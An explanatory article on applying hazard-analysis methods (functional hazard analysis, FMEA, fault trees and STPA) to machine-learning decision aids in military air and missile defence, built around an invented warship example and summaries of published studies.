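# Hazard analysis for AI decision aids in military command and control

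## What is an AI decision aid, and what is a hazard?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that examines how a system could cause harm, what would have to go wrong first, and how serious and likely the harm would be. Engineers have long used it for aircraft, weapons and industrial plant. Armed forces now have to apply it to AI decision aids, which are software that uses machine learning to inform or recommend a military decision that a person formally takes. This software does not fire weapons itself. It causes harm only when someone acts or holds back because of its advice, which makes it awkward to analyse with methods developed for hardware.

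The case for these aids rests mostly on speed. Tactical decisions can overwhelm people as threats grow in number, speed, diversity and lethality, according to *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), which summarizes a year-long project at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. The researchers also concluded that aids for weapons decisions bring new and potentially dangerous safety risks, with root causes that may be hard to detect, predict or prevent.

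### Command and control, and where the aid sits

Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over forces, together with the staff, communications and procedures that carry information up and orders down. Battle management is command and control during a fight, when commanders and their crews match sensors, weapons and forces to threats. The kill chain is the sequence they work through for each target, from detecting it to attacking it and assessing the result. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School student project, divides an air and missile defence engagement into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment (the check on whether the shot worked). Its examples of battle-management aids include software that helps an operator decide, predicts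 how an engagement will turn out, or tells friend from foe.

Another common description of military decision-making is the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd introduced. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show where decision-support software fits in. While people observe and orient, the software sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation from scattered data. When they decide, it can generate, evaluate and rank possible courses of action. The ranking matters for safety because a commander with little time may look only at the top of the list.

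A decision aid differs from an autonomous weapon system, which selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, take that definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross and argue that the long debate over autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that may have more influence. The research organisation CNA (2019) also treated autonomy and decision aids as separate applications in its safety advice to the US Navy.

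A decision aid differs from an automated system in who makes the decision, though the software may be identical. A program that classifies radar tracks can feed an operator's screen or a launcher. Who decides can also change during a fight. Johnson and colleagues argue that the level of automation has to adapt to the situation, so that operators weigh options when they have time, while very short warning may force engagement decisions into a more automated mode. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and the think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures. A person's formal approval is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself, particularly where automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking) is at work. Nadibaidze and colleagues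 caution that words such as "aid" and "support" presuppose that the software helps, although in some reported uses it appears to have diminished the human role.

### How a model learns, and why unfamiliar inputs defeat it

Militaries used computerised decision support for decades before machine learning. The older programs follow rules that people wrote, and an engineer can read and check those rules. For example, a program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it always gives the same answer for the same figures.

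A machine-learning model has no such list of rules. Its developers collect examples, say thousands of radar tracks, each with a label such as "fighter", "airliner" or "missile". The model is a large formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs each example through the formula, compares the output with the correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the formula reproduces most of the labels and, if training has gone well, gives correct ones for new tracks of a similar kind. It has captured statistical regularities in the examples, which may or may not be the features that make an aircraft dangerous. If nearly every fast, descending track in the collection was an attack, speed and descent will push the output towards "hostile" for any aircraft.

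Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. War readily produces such differences. An enemy may field a new missile, airliners may take unusual routes to avoid the fighting, or a damaged aircraft may fly in a way that no test pilot would. The model still returns a label for these inputs, often with a high score, because ordinary training does not require it to flag unfamiliar inputs. Johnson and colleagues accordingly list data among their fundamental reasons for concern, and insist that it must represent the operational scenario. They also describe AI systems as non-deterministic and adaptive, which is true of only some. A model whose parameters the developers freeze before fielding can be as repeatable as the fuel formula, including in its mistakes.

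### An invented example: 40 seconds

In an invented example, a warship is patrolling near a civil air route in wartime. Its radar picks up an aircraft that sends no identification signal and does not answer the radio. The ship's air-defence aid labels the aircraft hostile with 95% confidence and recommends engaging it. The operator has 40 seconds to approve or reject the recommendation. After that, if the aircraft is attacking, the ship can no longer stop it.

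At best, the 95% means that 19 out of every 20 aircraft with this score turn out to be hostile. That can hold only while the traffic resembles the training data. Suppose half the aircraft in the training data were hostile, but only one in 100 unidentified aircraft near this air route is. Evidence that justified a 95% score in the training data favours "hostile" by 19 to 1. Near the route, the odds before considering that evidence are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 99, so the probability that the aircraft is hostile is about 16%, although the screen still shows 95%.

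Even this calculation favors the aid, because it assumes that hostile and harmless aircraft look on radar as they did in the training data. If they don't, the 19 to 1 figure is also wrong, and the operator cannot tell by how much.

### From bad data to harm

Now suppose the aircraft is a damaged allied plane flying home with a broken transponder, the device that should identify it. The training data contained almost no recordings of damaged friendly aircraft. Safety engineers have a term for each step that follows, and the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard practice better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines most of them.

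The gap in the data is the causal factor, which the standard defines as one or several mechanisms that trigger a hazard. Because of the gap, the aid labels a friendly aircraft hostile. This mislabeling is the failure mode, the particular way in which a component, function or person fails to do what is needed. (The 2012 text does not define "failure mode". It defines "mode" in a different sense, as a condition of the system such as maintenance or storage.) The hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. Here, the condition is that an armed ship's operator has a false "hostile" label on the screen and almost no time to question it. Nobody has been harmed yet, and the operator may still reject the advice. If the operator approves it and the missile kills the aircraft's crew, a mishap has occurred.

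Analysts sometimes divide the chain of events differently. A team that studies only the classifier treats the wrong label as the final outcome, while a team that studies the whole ship treats it as one cause among several. Either choice works if the team applies it consistently, but a list that mixes causes, failures and hazards will count some dangers twice and miss others.

Severity is the size of the consequences. A single death or a loss of $10 million or more puts a mishap in the top category, Catastrophic. Probability is the likelihood of the mishap, which requires more than a wrong label. For the allied crew to die, the aid must mislabel the aircraft, the operator must approve and the missile must hit. The 95% on the screen concerns one aircraft, whereas the standard's probability levels cover the life of an item or a whole fleet. Risk is the combination of severity and probability,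 which the Department of Defense reads from a matrix.

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If analysts judge that shooting down an ally is unlikely but possible in the life of the ship's system, they rate the probability Remote and the risk Serious. In this matrix, a hazard that could kill is rated at least Medium unless it is Eliminated, a level reserved for mishaps that have become impossible. Under the standard, doctrine, training or warnings cannot bring a hazard to that level. For software that only advises, MIL-STD-882E separately grades how much control the software has over the hazard.

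### Which combat outcomes count as mishaps?

Weapons exist to kill and destroy, so safety engineers need a way to tell a mishap from a success. MIL-STD-882E uses intent to separate the two, defining a mishap as an event or series of events that results in "unintentional" death, injury, occupational illness, damage or loss. Environmental harm also counts, even when it comes from planned events. Shooting down an enemy bomber is clearly not a mishap. The invented case is harder to classify because the operator meant to destroy the aircraft on the screen.

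The rules for reporting accidents have the same difficulty. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), an instruction last amended in 2019, contains a flowchart whose result depends on whether the outcome of the event was intended. The answer is yes if the outcome is described as "the aircraft was destroyed" and no if it is described as "an allied crew died". The instruction removes this ambiguity for friendly fire, which it defines to include forces who direct fire at "what is thought to be a hostile force". The instruction requires both a legal and a safety investigation of every such incident, so an attack on friendly forces through mistaken identity is a mishap.

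If the aircraft had been an airliner, the friendly-fire definition would not have covered its passengers, but the general one would have, because it includes injuries to people outside the department when the department's activities cause them through an unplanned event. MIL-STD-882E does not limit who the victims may be, and it requires analysts to consider effects on the public. The department made this explicit in September 2023 with an amendment called Change 1. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the amendment added a definition of "civilian harm" and listed mitigation of such harm among the requirements that programmes must identify. The new term is wider than "mishap" in one respect, because it covers civilian casualties from military operations during hostilities whether or not anyone intended or expected them. It would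 therefore seem to include deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted.

The remaining case is the missed threat. Suppose the aircraft is an enemy after all, the operator distrusts and rejects the recommendation, and a missile kills 20 sailors. Or suppose the aid labels the attacker friendly and never raises an alarm. Should either case count as a mishap, or is it a combat loss?

Read literally, the definition of a mishap in MIL-STD-882E can be stretched to cover this case, because sailors have died and nobody on their own side intended it. The standard also recognises harm by omission, since a function is safety-critical if its failure to operate would lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap. But the enemy did intend the deaths, and the definition doesn't specify whose intention counts. Other passages suggest excluding the case. The foreword refers to protecting people from accidental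 death, and the Department of Defense defines system safety as the pursuit of acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness, which seems to treat stopping the enemy as separate from safety. The list of amendments in Hales shows no change to the definition of a mishap.

The reporting rules are much clearer. The Department of Defense exempts damage or injury caused by direct enemy action, but not suspected friendly fire, and the Department of the Navy (2018) counts an event in a combat zone only if it did not result from direct enemy action. But these rules govern what units report after an event and do not bind designers beforehand. MIL-STD-882E cites the reporting instruction but gives its own text precedence where the two conflict. A programme may therefore enter a missed threat in its hazard log, but could also defend leaving it out as a mission failure.

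Cruz and colleagues count a missed attack as a hazard. For a ship defending itself with an aid that suffers from poor training data, they drew one failure tree for an incoming hostile attack and another for an attack on non-hostiles. They assessed the risks with a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so their choice does not settle how MIL-STD-882E should be read. It is still the sounder choice for this kind of software, because reducing one error can increase the other. If designers set an aid to recommend engagement only above 99% confidence, it would recommend fewer attacks on allies and airliners but would also miss more real attackers. In a hazard log that records only wrongful attacks, that change would look like a pure gain in safety.

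## How do analysts look for hazards?

Safety analysts have more than 100 techniques to choose from but regularly apply only a few, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Four techniques are especially useful for decision aids. Functional hazard analysis starts from what the system must do, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the system's parts, fault tree analysis starts from the mishap, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and machines give.

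### Functional hazard analysis

Analysts can carry out a functional hazard analysis before anyone has chosen a radar or trained a model, because they need only a list of the system's functions. For each function, they ask what would happen if the system did not perform it, performed it wrongly or performed it at the wrong time. They then record the worst credible consequence and its severity.

For the warship with 40 seconds to decide, the list might include detecting aircraft, identifying them, recommending a response and showing that recommendation to the operator. Identification can fail in several ways. If the aid gives no label, the operator has to identify the aircraft unaided and may let an attacker through. If it labels an ally hostile, the ship may shoot the ally down. If it labels an attacker friendly, the operator may never look at the aircraft. If the right label comes late, the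 operator has less time to decide. Any of these failures could kill people, so identification deserves far more scrutiny than a function such as recording the engagement for later training.

That result comes early, when the design is still easy to change, but it doesn't explain why the aid would mislabel anything. It also depends on which functions the analysts listed. If nobody listed "warn the operator that this aircraft is unlike the training data," the analysis will not identify the missing warning as a failure.

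### Failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA works forward from each part of a system to the consequences of its failure. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. Analysts divide the system into components, state the function of each, and list its failure modes with their causes and effects. They then rate the risk and choose countermeasures. The rating is usually a "risk priority number", the product of three scores. The effect of a failure at one level becomes the failure mode at the next level up, as in these two rows for the warship.

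| Item | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track classifier | Label each aircraft | Labels an ally hostile | Almost no damaged friendly aircraft in the training data | The aid recommends engaging an ally | None |
| Air-defence aid | Recommend a response | Recommends engaging an ally | Wrong label from the classifier | The ship may shoot down the ally | The operator, within 40 seconds |

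The team has to write similar rows for the display, the radio, the identification receiver and the clock that time-stamps the radar data. This is tedious, but it forces the team to consider parts nobody suspected.

Sulaman and colleagues say the main limitation of FMEA is that analysts consider one cause at a time. They also observe that software often behaves incorrectly without failing in the traditional sense. The classifier in the first row, for example, is computing exactly as its parameters specify, and the row exists only because the analysts chose to count a wrong answer as a failure.

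### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, where they needed to find the combinations of failures that could cause an accidental launch. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, explains the procedure. Analysts put the mishap at the top and ask what could directly cause it. Under an AND gate, all the listed events must occur. Under an OR gate, any one is enough. The analysts repeat the question for each cause until they reach events that they decide not to divide further. The Naval Postgraduate School students drew their missile-defence trees in this general way. A small tree for the warship might look like this:

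```
The ship fires on an allied aircraft
└── AND
    ├── The operator sees a false "hostile" label
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── A: the classifier mislabels the aircraft
    │       └── B: the display shows another aircraft's label
    ├── The ship receives no friendly identification signal
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── C: the aircraft's transponder is broken
    │       └── D: the ship's receiver is broken
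    └── E: the operator approves the engagement
```

A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that is enough to cause the mishap, but only if all of them occur. This tree has four: A-C-E, A-D-E, B-C-E and B-D-E. Event E, the operator approving a false recommendation, is in all four, so making it less likely reduces the risk from every combination. FMEA does not show these combinations, because it lists the broken transponder and the wrong label in separate rows.

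If the events are independent, analysts can multiply their probabilities. Suppose that one allied aircraft in 100 has a broken transponder, that the classifier mislabels one in 100, and that the operator approves half of the false recommendations. A, C and E would then coincide for one aircraft in 20,000. But damage that breaks a transponder can also change how an aircraft flies. If the classifier mislabels half of the aircraft with broken transponders, the probability rises to one in 400, 50 times higher. Thomas warns that heat or vibration can likewise raise several hardware failure rates at once.

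Thomas is a developer of STPA, so he is not a neutral judge of fault trees, but his examples are specific. One published tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system left out the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice an alert. Another, for a new airspace procedure, left out the possibility that air traffic control never checks the aircraft's relative speeds. Fault tree analysis has no systematic way of finding causes and no rule for when to stop. The collision-avoidance tree stops at a controller who believes that an alert is false. Engineers can do little about that belief until they know the reason for it, which may be a history of false alarms. The warship's tree has the same weakness at event E.

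### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control. They can happen when a part fails, but also when parts that all work as designed interact unsafely. The practitioners' handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives an example, without a date or source, from US Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. As a planned test required, a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. Designers had programmed the software to substitute a better-placed missile if something blocked the selected one's path. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile instead.

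The analysis has four steps. In the first, analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent and on the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas count as a loss anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, including failure of the mission. An attack that the aid misses therefore belongs in the analysis, with no need to settle whether it is a "mishap". Two hazards will do for the warship:

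- H-1: the ship's fire endangers an allied or civilian aircraft.
- H-2: an attacker comes too close for the ship to stop it.

In the second step, analysts draw the system as control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller selects commands using decision rules and a "process model", a representation of the state of the process. For a human controller, the decision rules are procedures and the process model is a mental model.

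```
OPERATOR
  Decision rules: training, orders on when to fire
  Mental model:   what the aircraft is, where it is,
                  how far to trust the aid
     |                                ^
     | permission to fire             | label, confidence,
     v                                | recommendation
SHIP'S WEAPONS                   DECISION AID
     |                                ^
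     | missile                        | radar tracks
     v                                |
AIRCRAFT NEAR THE SHIP ---------->  RADAR
```

The aid's recommendation is drawn as feedback because the aid has no authority over the operator. An analyst who drew the recommendation as a command would probably get much the same results, since later steps examine both commands and feedback.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Suppose the operator's approval gives the weapons permission to fire, and the permission lasts until the operator withdraws it.

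| Kind of unsafe control action | Permission to fire in the example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator withholds it while the ship can still stop an attacker | H-2 |
| Given wrongly | The operator gives it when the aircraft is a damaged ally | H-1 |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The operator gives it too late to stop an attacker | H-2 |
| | The operator gives it before anyone has tried the radio | H-1 |
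| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The operator withdraws it before the ship can fire a second missile that it needs | H-2 |
| | The operator leaves it in force after the aircraft has identified itself as friendly | H-1 |

Each entry describes the true situation, which may differ from what the operator believes. Analysts can reverse the entries to get safety constraints, such as a rule that permission must lapse once an aircraft identifies itself as friendly. Leveson and Thomas claim that these four kinds are provably complete. Even if they are right, the contexts are not complete, so analysts still have to think of cases such as the damaged ally themselves.

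In the fourth step, analysts work backward around the loop to explain why each unsafe action might occur. The controller may have received false feedback, late feedback or none, or may have misread correct feedback. In the handbook's aircraft-braking example, a filter delays the wheel-speed reading after touchdown, so the brake computer still registers the aircraft as airborne and does not brake.

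A similar delay could occur on the warship. An enemy aircraft is approaching, and the aid correctly recommends engaging it. The aid needs ten seconds of radar data before making a recommendation, as its specification allows. During those ten seconds an allied fighter closes in on the enemy, so a missile launched now could hit either aircraft. The operator approves the recommendation well within the 40 seconds, and the allied crew may die even though the radar, aid, display and operator all performed as specified. The analysis would lead to new requirements, perhaps that the screen show the age of the data and that the aid withdraw a recommendation when another aircraft comes near the target.

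### What each method misses

An FMEA team could list "recommendation arrives late" as a failure mode, but a ten-second delay is within the specification, so it would not count as a failure. A fault tree would contain the scenario only if someone had already thought of it. Functional hazard analysis does cover lateness, but analysts would probably record it as a loss of decision time and could easily miss the allied fighter. Analysts are more likely to find the scenario with STPA because they check every control loop for late commands and late feedback.

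FMEA and fault trees can also have an advantage over STPA. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control diagram does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close components are or how a fire would spread. Suppose the aid's processor and the ship's identification receiver share a cabinet with one cooling fan, and both overheat when it fails. An FMEA team would examine the fan because it is on the parts list, and a fault tree can then show that this one failure feeds two branches of an AND gate. STPA does allow for component failures among its causes, but nothing in the loop diagram would lead analysts to the fan.

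### Do published comparisons favour STPA?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. STPA is their own method, and they cite only presentations at STPA workshops as evidence. Independent results are more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. The students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train-door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which is the closest of the three to a decision aid because it advises a pilot. They worked on paper so that the quality of software tools would not affect the result. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. The researchers found no significant difference in how the students rated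 the methods for applicability, understandability or ease of use.

The extra time contradicts the handbook's claim about cost, though the researchers limit this finding to analysts with little or no experience. The larger number of requirements is harder to interpret, because a count doesn't show whether the additional requirements would prevent serious accidents. STPA is also designed to produce requirements directly, whereas FMEA and fault trees are designed first to identify failures and their combinations.

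Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA with STPA on a car's forward collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not respond. They assessed the two sets of results qualitatively and found them similar. However, their FMEA was unusually broad, covering interface errors, security problems and real-time constraints as well as component defects. A team that limits FMEA to component defects might find a larger difference between the two methods' results.

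For functional hazard analysis, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems of interacting, software-intensive parts. Together, these comparisons are a good reason to add STPA to an analysis of a decision aid, but not to drop FMEA.

### Objections to STPA

One objection to hazard analysis is the effort it takes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes a small pilot at AI companies, in which one or two people would analyse a single threat. Someone already working in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks, and later analyses could reuse much of the first. These are recommendations, not measurements of the effort required. A navy could reuse the warship's loop diagram for each new version of the aid, but analysts would have to revisit the scenarios about wrong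 labels whenever developers retrained the model.

Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Thomas wrote in 2012 that people had applied STPA ad hoc, without rigorous procedures. He proposed listing the system's states systematically and checking, for each state, whether giving or withholding each command would be hazardous. For the warship, the list might combine three yes-or-no facts: whether the aircraft is hostile, whether the ship can still stop it, and whether an ally is nearby. That makes eight states, and 16 cases to check for each command. The analyst is less likely to skip a case but still has to choose the facts. A list without "ally nearby" would look complete but omit the late recommendation.

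Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, also found that analysts needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents. He extended the method to provide it and tried the extended version on a US Air Force product test. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that the older methods depend on the analyst too. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers analysing the same system to draw five different fault trees.

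For a defence programme, the most serious objection to STPA is that it produces no probabilities, which the Department of Defense needs for its risk matrix. Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA is designed as a worst-case method, and that software and people do not fail at random the way hardware does. They add that calculated figures can be badly misleading. A manufacturer of aircraft batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

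Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that training a model to raise the probability of a desirable output combines many dangerous situations into one score without specifying any of them. He prefers to assume that the model will fail and examine the safeguards around it.

This reply is convincing when the probabilities are guesses, but less so when developers can measure them. They can run the classifier on 10,000 recorded tracks and count its errors, and the result will be informative about traffic that resembles the recordings. A programme that can fix only five of the 50 scenarios found with STPA also needs some idea of which are likely, and that has to come from testing and operational records.

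### Adapting the methods to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, asked how much STPA has to change for machine learning. They applied the handbook to three systems: a linear-regression model that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns insulin doses by trial and error and injects them without human approval, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The basic steps still applied but needed adapting where a model was opaque, acted on its own or produced complex outputs. The result is a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

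PHASE covers a system's development as well as its operation, so the loops include the people who build the model. On the warship, one unsafe control action would be the data team releasing a training set without recordings of damaged friendly aircraft. Analysts would then ask what feedback that team receives. If crews never report wrong labels to the developers, the gap will persist through every retraining.

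Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE lets analysts find system-level hazards, including those that build up from separate small problems; take social causes into account; trace each harm to someone able to reduce it; and keep monitoring for new hazards. They base these claims on their reflections on their own three cases. The cases are good evidence that analysts can use PHASE on AI systems. The sepsis warning is the closest to a military aid because a person makes the decision. The cases did not test whether another team would find more hazards with PHASE than with FMEA.

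Looking for hazards can take a lot of work. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, stay closer to FMEA. They draw one observe-orient-decide-act loop for the person and another for the machine, mark each point where information crosses between them, and ask how that exchange could fail. For the machine's output they propose six properties to check:

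- Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always produce the same output?
- Stability: does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Uncertainty: how does the system handle and report confidence?
- Robustness: does performance decline gracefully near or just beyond the conditions that the designers planned for?

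These questions would add useful rows to the warship's FMEA. The damaged ally is a robustness problem, and the misleading 95% is an uncertainty problem. A label that keeps switching between "hostile" and "unknown" as the aircraft's height changes slightly would be a stability problem, which neither row above covers.

Larwood and colleagues also ask whether the operator uses the output as its designer intended. Their example, which they call a command-and-control assistant, is an imaginary aid for scheduling airport runways. If controllers find its recommendations hard to understand in time, they may learn to ignore them or may accept them without understanding. The example illustrates the procedure but does not show how many real failures the procedure would catch.

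In their slides *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) focus on orders. They expect most accidents in distributed autonomous systems to arise when a person or machine misinterprets information. They therefore add the rules of engagement, the commander's intent (the purpose and desired end state behind an order) and the transfer of authority to STPA's model of the controller. For each function, analysts ask what information the operator needs, where it comes from, what action results and what else could influence that action.

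On the warship, this might reveal that the aid still ranks responses under the previous order after the commander has ordered crews to accept more risk to the ship near the civil air route. McDermott and Folds illustrate the approach with a driver using the navigation app Waze and report no trial, so its value for military orders is only plausible.

### Language models as analysts' assistants

Engineers have begun to use large language models to draft hazard analyses. Siddique summarizes several tests of this approach. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. Qi and colleagues tested four models on a method for finding deviations from a design, and judged 19% to 37% of the scenarios valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for STPA. ChatGPT-4 is several generations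 old, so that error rate is weak evidence about current models.

Siddique's main concern is that a model's draft narrows what the human analyst considers, an effect he calls the competence shadow. Better models would not necessarily remove this concern. He describes four ways the narrowing happens. The draft sets the categories the analyst thinks in. Checking it leaves less time for an independent search. The analyst begins to doubt any hazard the model did not mention, and managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. He estimates that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, but he did not measure this.

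Siddique treats the four effects as multiplicative and concludes that the combined damage far exceeds an additive estimate. But multiplication alone gives a smaller total loss than addition. If each effect removed 20% of the analyst's remaining ability to find hazards, 41% would be left, whereas adding four 20% losses would leave only 20%. His conclusion therefore holds only if the effects make each other worse, as he argues time pressure does.

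Some evidence from outside safety engineering supports the underlying worry. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

Siddique suggests that analysts complete their own analysis before asking the model for gaps, or work separately from the model and let a lead analyst combine the results. They can also restrict the model to formatting and cross-checking against standards. On the warship project, the team would fill in its own table of unsafe control actions before it saw the model's. This is sensible and takes little extra effort, although Siddique derives the benefit from a mathematical model and does not demonstrate it with working analysts.

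*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself performs hazard analysis. In the warship example, one hazard of using such a tool would be giving it an incomplete description of the system. If an analyst left out allied fighters, the tool could return a long, fluent list of scenarios that omits the late recommendation.

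## Which failures appear along the kill chain?

In September 2021 Cruz and colleagues applied two of these approaches to decision aids for air and missile defence. They broke an engagement into functions, much as in a functional hazard analysis, and then drew fault trees for three imagined battles. They identified 30 general safety concerns and 29 specific failure modes.

The team consisted of five master's students who already worked in defence. Two came from the Missile Defense Agency, two from US Army engineering organisations, and one was a Marine Corps pilot and maintenance officer. Air and missile defence did not yet use machine learning, so they had no fielded aid to examine. They drew on a literature review and their own experience to describe how one might work. The failures they listed are therefore informed expectations, with no evidence of how often they occur.

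### Thirty safety concerns

Cruz and colleagues divided each of the four engagement functions into smaller tasks. "Sense" detects, tracks and identifies a threat. "Communicate" distributes that information, estimates what the threat could hit and chooses a course of action. "Engage" selects a launcher and fires an interceptor. If "kill assessment" finds a miss, the sequence starts again.

They then listed what could go wrong in each function and sorted the concerns into four types:

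- Operational failures occur within a system or between systems, as when a launcher malfunctions.
- AI programming failures are errors in the aid's software, as when it labels a hostile aircraft harmless.
- Human-machine failures include confusing displays, misread advice and lack of trust.
- Adversarial attacks include hacking, insider threats and tricks that cause a model to misidentify something.

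One concern can belong to several types, so the type columns below add up to more than 30.

| Function | Concerns | Operational | AI programming | Human-machine | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | 9 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Communicate | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Engage | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kill assessment | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 5 |

Sensing failures include missing a threat, losing track of it, confusing several threats and mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy. In the "communicate" stage, the aid may put threats in the wrong order, recommend a response too late or fail to win the operator's trust. In the "engage" stage, the chosen launcher may be offline or fire the wrong interceptor. In the "kill assessment" stage, the aid may report a miss as a kill, so nobody fires again.

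The engagement tables list no attacks under "communicate", which is odd because the team's first example of an adversarial attack is hacking the command-and-control network. The team put network attacks in a separate list of ten hazards common to all computer systems, alongside power loss and natural disasters. A programme that borrowed only the engagement tables would therefore have no enemy action in its analysis at the point where the commander decides.

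In the list of common hazards, Cruz and colleagues also say that the aid's contribution becomes more valuable where users lack knowledge or training. This judgement is questionable because it holds only when the aid is right. Untrained operators are less able to notice when the aid is wrong, which makes bad advice more dangerous.

### Operators who distrust missile-defence advice

In the first scenario, an intercontinental ballistic missile, probably carrying a nuclear warhead, is flying towards the United States. Commanders work out a response from their concept of operations, the standing plan for how they will fight. The aid works out its own response from the same sensor data, which may differ from theirs. The mishap is loss of life from the incoming missile or from the interceptors sent to stop it.

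The fault tree has four hazards, and under each Cruz and colleagues separate the failures of the users from those of the aid.

| Hazard | Failures by the users | Failures by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The response is too slow | They miss a time-critical decision, or do not follow timed procedures for working with the aid | It recommends a response late, or does not update an expired recommendation |
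| The countermeasure is ineffective | Their choice conflicts with the aid's recommendation | It miscalculates the countermeasure, or mishandles a misfire |
| The defence selects the wrong object to destroy | Their concept of operations is outdated, or their training is limited | It miscalculates the impact, or does not detect a faulty subsystem |
| The interceptor hits at the wrong place or time | They delay because recommendations conflict, or have an incorrect plan or training | It miscalculates the impact, or does not update an expired recommendation |

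The tree has 15 entries but only 13 distinct failure modes, because two of the aid's failures appear twice.

Although the scenario is about distrust, distrust is not one of the 13. It is the assumed background to the delays and conflicts, so the tree includes no reason for operators to doubt the aid. They might have seen it give false alarms, or they might know something it has no data on, in which case their doubt would protect people.

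In the tree, conflicting recommendations also count as a failure by the users. But a conflict shows only that at least one side is wrong, and that side could be the aid. When the team later compared all three scenarios, they classified the same conflict as an operational and AI programming failure, not a human-machine one. A safety team that used the tree to assign corrective work would retrain the operators, even though the later classification is a reason to examine the software.

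### A ship whose aid treats drone swarms as harmless

The second scenario is closer to the warship with 40 seconds to decide. A US destroyer with the Aegis combat system is patrolling contested waters. Its decision aid has data on many drone swarms, all harmless and probably there to watch the ship. When a much smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not recognise it as a threat, and the swarm attacks.

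The two trees for this scenario, one for the swarm's attack and one for firing on harmless drones, group nine failure modes under two hazards:

```
Misidentification
├── Training
│   ├── Faulty basic algorithms
│   ├── Outdated data on enemy tactics
│   └── Training data leaked to the enemy
└── Aid in use
    ├── Meaningless patterns treated as evidence
    ├── Training data lost or overwritten
    └── Wrong priority between new and old data

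Ineffective response
├── Training
│   └── Outdated data on enemy forces and weapons
└── Aid in use
    ├── Recommendation too late
    └── Ineffective engagement recommended
```

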